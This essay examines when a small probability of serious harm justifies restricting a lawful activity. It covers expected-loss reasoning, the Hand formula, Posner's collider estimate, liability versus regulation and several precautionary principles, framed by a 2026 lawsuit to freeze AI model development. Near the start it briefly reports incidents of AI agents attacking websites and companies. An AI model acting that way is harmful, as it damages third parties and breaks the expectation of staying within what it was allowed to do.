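# When a small probability of serious harm justifies restricting a lawful activity

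## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

A precautionary restriction is a ban, limit, delay or licence condition that a legislature, regulator or court places on a lawful activity before anyone has shown that the activity does harm. Many such restrictions are uncontroversial. *Precautionary Principle*, an encyclopedia chapter (Munthe, 2020), gives traffic rules, safety checks on medicines and the control of infectious disease as examples of areas where people already accept that a risk to others can justify limiting someone's freedom. Hard cases arise when a useful activity might cause a disaster and the experts who think the disaster unlikely cannot agree how unlikely it is.

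On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups brought a case of this kind in the San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the artificial-intelligence arm of SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to an Associated Press story that Boston 25 News ran as *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Congress has not regulated the technology, and the groups rely on California's law against unfair competition. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (2026). Their evidence includes a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked websites and companies, and statements by the companies' own leaders. CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and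 other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI development ending in disaster.

A legislator voting on a bill would face much the same question as the judge. How likely must a disaster be, and how good must the evidence for it be, before the state may stop people from doing something useful?

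Most of the vocabulary for answering this question comes from environmental policy, where the idea of acting early is called the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, trace its first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of it to control pollutants. Governments included another version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, and a meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread produced a third in 1998. The principle has always had critics. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) opens with a remark by Gary Marchant and Kenneth Mossman that it may be both the most innovative and the most reckless concept in environmental policy in a quarter of a century.

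### Damage, evidence, remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts, which Turner and Hartzell set out. The damage condition describes the feared harm, the knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence linking the activity to that harm must be, and the remedy applies when both conditions are met. The table breaks three well-known texts into these parts. The third is a European Union description of the principle that Carter and Peterson quote in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*.

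| Text | Damage feared | Evidence required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, short of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any harm to human health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | "Precautionary measures", with no further detail |
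| European Union description | Danger to human, animal or plant health, or to the environment | Data too thin for a complete evaluation of the risk | For example, stopping distribution or ordering withdrawal |

Per Sandin, another philosopher, proposed a similar scheme with a fourth element, which *A Precautionary Tale* lists as "command", meaning whether the rule obliges anyone to act or only allows it. The distinction matters because, as Turner and Hartzell note, a government could take no precautions and still comply with the Rio text, as long as it did not give scientific uncertainty as its excuse.

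Each condition can range from very lax to very demanding. Manson gave examples in his review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A demanding evidence condition would require precedents indicating that the technology causes the harm. A very lax one would require only that nobody has yet disproved the link beyond reasonable doubt, and almost any new technology would meet it. He also complained that writers on the subject use words like "catastrophic" and "irreversible" without defining them. If "irreversible" only means that recovery takes a long time, he asked how long would be too long.

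The conditions also depend on one another. The economist Alan Randall's general formula, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Precautionary Principles*, is roughly: given evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. Carter and Peterson describe a natural way to link the first two conditions, by requiring weaker evidence for worse damage. They see a difficulty, though, because people disagree about how bad a particular harm is. A regulator may consider the loss of an Alaskan salmon species grave while a construction company considers it minor, and they would then require different amounts of evidence for the same restriction.

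Setting the evidence condition is difficult even when everyone agrees about the damage. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. If the slightest indication of harm counts as a threat, the rule applies to every risky activity. If the rule requires solid evidence, it stops working in the cases of scientific uncertainty it was meant for.

### Probability, expected loss and the break-even point

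Suppose an activity is worth $1 billion a year to society, but some experts fear it could set off a disaster costing $10 trillion. An unlikely but very large harm like this is called a tail risk because it lies in the thin far end (the "tail") of the range of possible outcomes.

The expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is $10 trillion divided by 10,000, or $1 billion a year, which is exactly what the activity is worth. That probability is the break-even probability:

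break-even probability = yearly benefit ÷ loss from the disaster = $1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 10,000 a year

Above this threshold, the activity costs more on average than it brings in. But no actual year has the average loss of $1 billion. Almost every year has no loss, and one terrible year has a loss of $10 trillion.

The phrase "a year" also matters. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century, so the same risk can sound negligible or alarming depending on the period someone chooses. In the Associated Press's account, Amodei gave a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", without specifying a period or the size of the loss. His figure also doesn't show how much of the danger would come from the next model that any one defendant builds. To work out an expected loss, a court would need all three details, especially the last, because a restriction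 can remove only the part of a risk that the restricted activity adds. In the invented case, a complete ban removes the whole risk.

The example also assumes that someone has already put a dollar value on the disaster. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists usually do this by estimating what people would pay to avoid a harm or accept as compensation for it, which puts human lives and environmental damage on the same scale as profits. The dollar figures don't show who receives the $1 billion and who would suffer the disaster.

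### Chance and ignorance

The probability has so far been a single number, but in practice experts give a range. Suppose that in the invented case their median estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year, and they are 95% confident that the true figure lies between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom. The break-even probability, 1 in 10,000, falls inside the range, at ten times the median and a tenth of the top.

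Uncertainty about a disaster has two sources. The first is chance. Someone who knew that the probability of a disaster next year was exactly 1 in 100,000 still could not say whether one would happen, just as someone who knows that a die is fair cannot say how it will land. The second is ignorance of the probability itself, as with a die that may be loaded. Philosophers call this epistemic uncertainty. More research can reduce it, but cannot help to predict the next throw of a die already known to be fair.

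Decision theorists define their terms a little differently, and their use of ordinary words can mislead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "risk" for cases where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. Under "uncertainty", the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing, partial or imprecise. Under "ignorance", even the list of outcomes is incomplete. The invented case counts as uncertainty because its outcomes are known but its probability is very imprecise, though that is still much better than having no idea of the probability.

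Carter and Peterson illustrate why the distinction matters for policy with two activities that might wipe out a species of salmon. We are certain that the first has a 0.3 probability of doing so, but have only a weakly justified belief that the second has a 0.8 probability. The second activity has the higher probability but the weaker evidence, so deciding which is the better candidate for restriction requires a principle for trading off probability against quality of evidence. Decision theorists disagree about how much the width of a range of probabilities, as well as its middle, should affect the decision.

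### The two errors

A decision-maker can mistakenly restrict a safe activity or permit an unsafe one. Statisticians call the first mistake a false positive, or type I error, and the second a false negative, or type II error. With the same evidence, reducing the risk of one error usually increases the risk of the other.

Scientists usually guard against false positives with good reason. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a false claim, once accepted, distorts later work, while a real effect missed today can still be found later. A regulator's mistakes have different consequences. In the encyclopedia's example, by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Steel concludes that how much evidence a regulator should require before calling a technology safe is partly a value judgement, because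 it depends on how bad needless regulation is compared with harm to health or the environment. That seems right, and it applies to decisions to restrict as well as decisions not to. Munthe insists that both precaution and the lack of it have moral downsides, since any measure against a risk brings costs and risks of its own.

The two errors in the invented case are banning the activity when it would never have caused the disaster, which costs about $1 billion every year, and permitting it when it does cause the disaster, which costs about $10 trillion once.

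With tail risks, people can also rarely tell from experience which error they have made. Suppose the true probability of disaster were 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the break-even point. There would still be about a 95% chance of fifty years without a disaster, and by then most people would regard the activity as proven safe. A ban provides even less evidence, because nobody can observe the disaster it may have prevented.

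The evidence will often be too thin to settle the matter, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof, that is, who has to produce the evidence. The Wingspread statement puts this burden on the proponent of the activity. Critics have objected that nobody can prove anything absolutely safe, but the encyclopedia treats this as a misreading, because the proponent has to show safety only up to a set standard, and the argument is then about the standard. Who bears the burden also affects how much anyone finds out. A company has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but it may prefer not to look if it can sell the product until somebody else proves harm.

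### Remedies from a warning to a ban

People who argue about precaution often talk as if the only options were to allow the activity or to forbid it. Steel and Munthe both object to this. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of measure: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm if it comes, and arranging in advance to repair the damage afterwards. In order of how heavily they weigh on the activity, the tools available to a legislator or judge run roughly as follows:

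- a warning to the public, or a label on the product
- a duty to study the risk and report what turns up
- a duty to set money or equipment aside for repairing any damage
- a licence with conditions, such as safety tests or outside inspection
- a cap on the scale or type of the activity
- a delay until a set date, or until some piece of evidence is in
- withdrawal of a product already on sale
- a permanent ban

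A warning or a duty to report, at the top of the list, leaves people free to carry on much as before, so it is more an alternative to a precautionary restriction than an example of one. From the licence downwards, the state limits what people may do. The order is approximate, because a strict licence can be more burdensome than a short delay.

Plaintiffs suing AI companies have already asked for restrictions of differing severity. The San Francisco plaintiffs want one of the most severe, a court order against all new models from five companies. The Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 Florida asked a judge for a milder order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which would work much like a licence condition. A group of eight states wants OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.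 That requirement would amount to a ban rather than a condition if nobody could meet it.

Remedies also differ in how much evidence they produce about the threat. Randall argues that a good remedy should both protect people and produce such evidence, and he would accept weaker initial evidence for a remedy that is likely to do both. A cap that allows a smaller version of the activity while inspectors watch it might meet this standard, whereas an outright ban would usually produce less evidence.

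Suppose the legislator in the invented case can leave the activity alone, ban it, or partially cap it. The cap would remove 80% of the risk and 30% of the benefit, so society would give up $300 million a year, keep $700 million, and face one fifth of the original probability of disaster.

### Four views on when to restrict

On the cost-benefit view, the legislator should restrict the activity when the expected loss avoided exceeds the loss the restriction would cause. Defenders of the precautionary view would restrict it if there is a credible threat of catastrophe, even without a reliable estimate of its probability. On the rights view, the decision depends on whether the people exposed to the risk have a claim against anyone imposing it on them. On the evidence-threshold view, the activity stays unrestricted until the probability of harm, or the evidence for it, passes a set level.

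## The cost-benefit view: restrict when the expected loss outweighs the benefit

People who take the cost-benefit view measure everything at stake in a restriction in one unit, usually money. They count the lives and property a disaster would destroy and what society gives up by restricting the activity. Delaying a medicine, for example, harms people, even if nobody can name them. A legislator who holds this view compares all the available remedies, including partial ones, and chooses the one that leaves society best off on average.

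Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, gives an example of what can go wrong when risks aren't compared on a common scale. A regulator has one preliminary study on each of two new pesticides. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, while B shows no sign of it. If the regulator assumes the worst about every substance until someone proves it safe, it has to control A and B equally strictly, which is clearly a bad use of inspectors. With even rough probabilities, it would concentrate on A. Tomasik concedes that he is attacking a popular oversimplification of the precautionary principle, and he thinks expected-value reasoning also supports great caution about unprecedented technologies.

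The cost-benefit view need not be permissive. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Their argument does not rely on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

### From a sunken barge to a general test

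The legal version of the idea comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge in New York Harbor. In January 1944, two men from a tug carelessly adjusted the barge's mooring lines. The barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

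The court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what is now called the Hand formula, an owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L. Hand put no numbers into the formula, and he ruled only that in a busy wartime harbor, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless the attendant had an excuse. The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

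Hand was deciding who should pay after an accident, but the same comparison works in advance. *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 legal article about stopping a particle collider by court order, applies it to injunctions. The article adds the expected loss, P × L, to the activity's other costs and compares the total with the expected benefit.

For restrictions in general, let p be the yearly probability of the disaster and L the loss if it happens. Without a restriction the expected loss is p × L. A restriction that removes a share r of the risk leaves an expected loss of (1 − r) × p × L, so it saves the difference, r × p × L. If the restriction costs society C a year, the legislator should adopt it when

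r × p × L > C

For a complete ban, r is 1 and C is the activity's whole benefit, so the activity should stop once p passes the break-even probability.

In the invented case, the experts' median estimate of 1 in 100,000 gives an expected loss of $100 million a year, against a benefit of $1 billion, so the legislator should not ban the activity. The partial cap also fails the test, since it would prevent 80% of that loss, or $80 million, but cost $300 million. Both verdicts would change if the true probability were near the top of the experts' range, and the test does not specify which estimate to use.

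When several remedies are available, one can pass the cost-benefit test and still be worse than another. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the ban would exactly break even, while the cap would save $800 million at a cost of $300 million, leaving society $500 million a year better off. Moving from the cap to the ban removes the last fifth of the risk for an extra $700 million, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above about 1 in 2,900. The cap itself becomes worthwhile at about 1 in 27,000, so it is the best of the three choices over the wide range between those two probabilities. Parson (2007) points out in *The Big One* that Hand left it unclear whether he meant to compare total costs and savings or the extra cost and saving of each further step. Only the step-by-step comparison reliably finds the best level of precaution.

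Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied this kind of reasoning to tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). He argued that sirens and better emergency services would have saved many victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami, probably for less than the average losses that tsunamis cause. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but he thought it would cost too much except in the most exposed or least valuable places.

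### Posner's collider

Posner had already applied the method to a much more unusual risk in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which Parson reviewed at length. Before a new particle collider started at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until the Earth was destroyed. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds.

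According to Parson, Posner assumed that the collider would bring benefits worth $250 million a year for ten years. Discounted at 3% a year, those benefits have a present value of about $2.1 billion. The collider cost $1.7 billion, so its net benefit was about $400 million, not counting the strangelet risk.

He then valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, doubling 6 billion deaths to allow for people who would never be born and valuing each life at $50,000. He used a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's life after discounting. Subtracting the $500 million from $400 million gives minus $100 million, so on these figures nobody should have built the collider.

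A small change in Posner's inputs could reverse the result, because they give a break-even probability of roughly 1 in 12 million a year, only just below the figure he chose. Parson shows how defensible changes to the inputs alter the answer. The table changes one input at a time. The last row uses Parson's estimate that a conventional value of life would make extinction 40 to 100 times as costly.

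| Inputs | Cost of the risk over ten years | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's own | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Benefits of $200 million a year | $500 million | about −$500 million |
| Probability of 1 in 500 million a year (European assessment) | $10 million | about +$390 million |
| Probability of 1 in 500 billion a year (lowest Brookhaven figure) | $10,000 | about +$400 million |
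| Conventional value of life | $20–50 billion | about −$20 to −$50 billion |

Posner also derived his probability from upper bounds, although an expected loss should use a best estimate, which might be far lower. He interpolated between figures from the Brookhaven and European safety assessments, one of which came from an early draft. Both teams had calculated how likely the disaster could be at most, partly from the fact that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays.

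Parson thinks the exercise is useful because it forces people to ask what a collider is for, but that in practice they would decide on other grounds and construct the numbers afterwards. This seems right for the strangelet. Posner's treatment of asteroids is much more convincing, since astronomers can count the objects that come near the Earth and study past impacts. He considered a two-kilometer asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a probability of about 1 in 250,000 a year. At $2 million a life, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, while governments were spending about $4 million a year on the danger. Even if the true expected loss were a hundredth of Posner's figure, there would be a strong case for spending more, as long as some measure could reduce the risk. Parson points out that if none can, the right amount to spend is zero.

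### What a death costs

Economists price deaths by what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $5 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death among them on average. Economists call that $5 million the value of a statistical life, although no one has agreed to die for that amount.

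Posner accepted values of a few million dollars per life for ordinary risks but cut them a hundredfold for probabilities below 1 in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson objects that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk already shrinks with the risk. At $5 million a life, avoiding a 1 in 10 million chance of death is worth 50 cents, and the discount would cut that to half a cent without any evidence that people value it so little. People also often overestimate small risks that they find unfamiliar or dreadful. The discount has the strange result that Posner prices an asteroid strike that kills a quarter of humanity at $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for killing everyone, simply because the strike is more likely.

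In the invented case, the dollar value placed on the disaster matters as much as its probability. At the median estimate, the ban would pass the cost-benefit test if that value were above $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and the cap would pass above $37.5 trillion. Two people who agreed about all the science could disagree about the law because only one of them counted future generations.

Some economists measure the harm of mass deaths as the fall in consumption (spending on goods and services) that would be equally bad. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) uses this method to estimate that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. Values this large make it risky to judge each threat on its own. If a dozen disasters each justified giving up a tenth of consumption, no society could afford to avert them all. *Averting Catastrophes*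 (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) argues that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when a society faces several potential catastrophes at once, because the decision about each one depends on the others.

### When liability can replace a restriction

Even a restriction that passes the test may be unnecessary if the threat of lawsuits already makes companies careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) argued that the choice between liability after an accident and regulation before it depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability is appropriate for the ordinary accidents that lead to lawsuits, while serious hazards to health or the environment usually call for regulation as well.

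Liability has an advantage when companies know more than the regulator. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that a regulator who cannot tell companies apart must set them all the same safety standard. Low-risk companies then take too much care and high-risk companies too little. A company that expects to pay for any harm can instead fit its precautions to its own risk. If it spends x on care, society wants it to minimize

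x + p(x) × h

where p(x), the probability of an accident, falls as x rises, and h is the harm. But the company's own interest is to minimize

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

where q is the chance that someone sues it and y is its assets. The two expressions match only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full.

Companies often can't pay for all the damage they might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety.

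Suppose one company runs the activity in the invented case, keeps the entire $1 billion a year and owns assets of $50 billion. It can't lose more than $50 billion, so if it cared only about money, it would carry on until the probability of disaster reached 1 in 50 a year. Society's break-even probability is two hundred times lower. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of liability would have no effect.

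Shavell considers several ways to correct the incentives. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay a premium equal to the expected loss, so they would stop activities that weren't worth their risks. But if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, full cover may make it less careful. It's also hard to see who would insure a loss of $10 trillion, since the insurer could run out of money too. A minimum-asset rule would exclude companies that could pay the expected loss but not the actual one. Safety rules directly require companies to take care, but a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may continue an activity that society would be better off without. For a disaster far larger than any company's assets, a cap or ban on the activity itself may therefore be the only effective remedy.

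Liability is still useful alongside regulation when companies have enough to lose from lawsuits. In Shavell's model, the regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires.

### Who loses, and what cannot be replaced

One objection to the cost-benefit view is that it can be unfair. The $1 billion a year might go to shareholders in one country, while a disaster would harm everyone. The standard way of pricing lives can make this worse, because richer people can pay more to avoid a small risk, so protecting them appears to be worth more.

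Defenders can answer part of this by adding up people's well-being instead of their willingness to pay. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) compares ordinary, unweighted cost-benefit analysis with methods that do this. Some of these methods are "prioritarian", meaning they give extra weight to people who are worse off. Defenders can also reply that governments can correct unfair results through taxes and compensation. That works for a noisy airport, but nobody can compensate the dead, and a large enough catastrophe may leave no money to compensate the survivors.

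Others object to putting any price on something irreplaceable. Reviewing Posner's book in Mises Daily, which a libertarian institute publishes, one critic called his $600 trillion figure a "reductio ad absurdum" of the whole approach. The usual reply is that the decision implies a price even if nobody names one. A legislator who accepts the other figures and permits the invented activity at the median estimate is treating the disaster as less bad than losing $100 trillion. It may be more honest to show the legislature that figure than to hide it.

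I would accept this reply for a large but limited disaster, such as the loss of a city, but it is much weaker for extinction. The value of a statistical life is based on the small risks people accept to themselves, when they expect the world to carry on if they die. Multiplying that value by the world's population leaves out the loss of that world, and Posner's doubling is only a guess at this loss. Putting a much higher price on extinction creates a different problem, since even a minute probability of it could then outweigh any benefit.

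## The precautionary view: act on a credible threat before its probability is known

The cost-benefit test needs a probability, and in the invented case its result depends on which part of the experts' range the legislator uses. If there is a credible way for the activity to cause a catastrophe, people who take the precautionary view would restrict it before that range narrows, even at a cost that the median estimate does not justify. They disagree about how credible the threat must be and how much society should give up to avoid it.

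### What Rio and Wingspread require

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration asks states to apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". When a threat of serious or irreversible damage exists, they may not cite scientific uncertainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures", though they may still decline to act because a measure costs too much.

The Wingspread Statement is more demanding. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and precautionary measures "should be taken" whether or not they are cost-effective. According to the text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision process must also be open, informed and democratic, include the people who might be affected, and examine every alternative, including no action.

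In the invented case, a legislator who followed Rio could not reject the partial cap just because the experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand. She could still reject it as poor value, since at the median estimate it costs $300 million a year to save $80 million. Wingspread would require her to act, but it doesn't specify whether a warning label would be enough. Turner and Hartzell add that it doesn't identify who must take the measures or pay for them. They also point out that protecting health can conflict with protecting the environment. Genetically modified crops might reduce hunger while damaging ecosystems, so the statement could support either growing them or refusing to as a precaution.

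The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak versions of the precautionary principle, like the Rio Declaration's, trivial because no reasonable person demands complete proof before taking a precaution. But governments and companies have often used missing proof as a reason to do nothing. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Daniel Steel found that many of the cases critics cite as excessive precaution involved no regulation, and that most of the actual measures were mild, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. If delay is more common than excessive precaution, even a weak rule against delay is useful, though such a rule doesn't tell the legislator which measure to choose.

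### Gardiner's conditions for planning around the worst case

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the outcome of 15 is 99% likely.

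In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited maximin to situations where it looks sensible. He adapted his conditions from John Rawls's work on justice:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure
- the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes
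- those outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count

Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. He thinks climate policy also meets the conditions, and that people who disagree about it mostly disagree about whether it does.

The conditions for using maximin plausibly hold in the invented case. The experts' range is very wide, a $10 trillion disaster may well be unacceptable, and a rich society could manage without $1 billion a year. Maximin would then recommend the ban. But the rule gives no useful guidance to a legislator who can't eliminate a threat, as the partial cap shows. A disaster remains possible under the cap, and the activity brings a smaller benefit than it would if unrestricted, so the worst outcome is worse than under no restriction. Maximin therefore ranks the cap below doing nothing, although the cap removes 80% of the risk.

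Steel's broader complaint is that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. Many decision rules recommend a cheap measure that is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, Steel notes, so the example gives little guidance for cases where precaution is expensive. Greg Bognar, another critic, argued that a utilitarian who treated all the outcomes as equally likely would reach the same answers as Gardiner. Defenders reply that assuming equal odds without evidence about them only creates an illusion of control. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't match people's intuitions even in the central cases, and that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation does better.

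Minimax regret is another rule that can be considered precautionary. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule minimizes the largest possible regret. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that iron acetate might save. Losing the lake counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to land animals as −5. If the treatment would have worked, doing nothing causes a regret of 7. If the treatment is useless or unnecessary, using it causes a regret of only 5, so under minimax regret the lake should be treated. Under maximin it should be left alone, because the worst outcome of treatment is −17, a dead lake and harmed animals. Some philosophers have defended each rule as the proper meaning of precaution, so advice to be careful does not settle whether to treat the lake.

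### Steel's version: match the remedy to the threat

Steel commits to neither rule. His principle starts from a restriction on how people decide: uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. An analyst using cost-benefit analysis breaks this restriction by refusing to recommend anything until reliable probabilities are available.

The decision-maker then specifies the damage, the evidence required and the remedy for the case. Steel calls each completed rule a "version" of the principle. One version might ban any activity that could cause irreversible harm. Another might require a company to switch to a feasible alternative, if one exists, once there is some scientific evidence of such harm.

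The remedy must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. *Consistency* requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. Steel's example of a failure is preemptive war. If every version that would have supported invading Iraq in 2003 would also have counted against the invasion, the principle could not justify it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

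To choose a version, Steel would first set a safety target and define harm as missing it. He would then use the least demanding evidence condition that still gives consistent advice. Suppose the legislator in the invented case wants the yearly probability of disaster to stay below 1 in 2,000, even on the experts' most pessimistic estimate. On that estimate, the probability is 1 in 1,000 if the activity is unrestricted, which is too high. The cap lowers it to 1 in 5,000 and costs less than the ban, so the cap is the more efficient choice. Only the ban would meet a stricter target of 1 in 10,000.

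Steel's principle clearly improves on maximin because it counts reducing a risk as a benefit, even if the risk is not eliminated. The difficult judgement is now where to set the safety target, which the principle does not specify.

### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a much stricter rule for far fewer cases. If people suspect that an action could severely harm health or the environment globally, nobody should take it unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and its proponents must supply the evidence. The rule covers only "ruin", meaning a total failure from which a system cannot recover.

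Repetition is central to their argument. In Read and Burnham, *Risky Business*, which Rupert Read wrote with David Burnham to explain the paper, the example is a man who jumps from a two-storey building. He may survive one jump, but if he keeps jumping he will eventually die. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each year, the chance that it does so within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1 in 1,000 a year over 1,000 years, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It isn't 100% because ruin can happen only once, so the formula counts only the first. The table applies the formula to the top, median and bottom of the experts' range from the invented case.

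| Yearly probability | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The calculation is right, but the chance of ruin approaches certainty only if the activity continues and its yearly risk doesn't shrink toward zero. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and people learn to reduce it by 1% each year. The total chance of ruin stays below 10%, however long they continue. The argument is therefore strongest against activities that people cannot make safer with practice or could not easily stop.

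Taleb and colleagues also reject cost-benefit analysis for these cases because the harm from ruin may be infinite. This argument goes too far, because if the harm is infinite, any probability of ruin above zero outweighs any benefit, and an option with a 1 in 10 chance of ruin has the same expected loss as one with a 1 in 10 billion chance. A legislator can still accept the point about repetition by treating the loss as enormous but finite and adding up the risk over the years.

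Limiting the rule to ruin keeps it from forbidding ordinary activities. Read and Burnham note that the worst result of crossing a road is terrible but limited. The invented $10 trillion disaster would probably fall outside the rule too, since a society could recover from it. Taleb and colleagues favor severe limits on genetically modified organisms, which they believe could do global harm, but see the dangers of nuclear energy as more limited and better understood. Read and Burnham fear that nearly identical crops planted over vast areas could fail together. Anyone who thinks that transferring a gene is not dangerous in itself will reject the comparison with ruin, and no formula for repeated risks can settle that disagreement.

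### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection is to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he describes as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. Regulation carries risks too. Banning a pesticide, for example, may reduce harvests. The principle would then forbid both using the pesticide and banning it, leaving the regulator paralyzed.

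One reply is that Sunstein chose an unusually extreme principle. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Defenders often add a de minimis threshold, a level of probability or evidence below which they ignore a risk. Steel agrees that Sunstein's objection can be answered, but not with a threshold, because the dangers of the precaution may also exceed it.

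Steel also rejects two other replies. Per Sandin argued that a precaution is always against a particular danger, so a doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery is being cautious about infection, whatever the drugs' effect on bacterial resistance. Steel answers that a sensible doctor would consider both infection and resistance. Others appeal to the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But regulating is also an act by the government, so this idea would count against harmful regulations too.

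Steel's own answer is the consistency requirement. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, describes a government considering solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. It might make a climate catastrophe less likely, but it might also cause a disaster that nobody has foreseen. If the evidence for both dangers meets the same standard, a version of the principle that recommends geoengineering to prevent the climate catastrophe also recommends against it, and so fails Steel's test. The government could look for another remedy or demand stronger evidence, but it may find no version that gives an answer. The requirement therefore stops the principle from contradicting itself, but it may leave the government without guidance when the dangers on both sides are comparable.

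### Pascal's wager and bare possibilities

Neil Manson objects to what he calls the catastrophe principle, the view that we should take precautions against any catastrophe we cannot rule out. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the mere possibility of eternal punishment outweighs anything they might lose by believing. The standard reply to Pascal is that there could be another god who rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. Similarly, any precaution might cause a catastrophe of its own. Banning the activity in the invented case might prevent a discovery that would have stopped a future plague.

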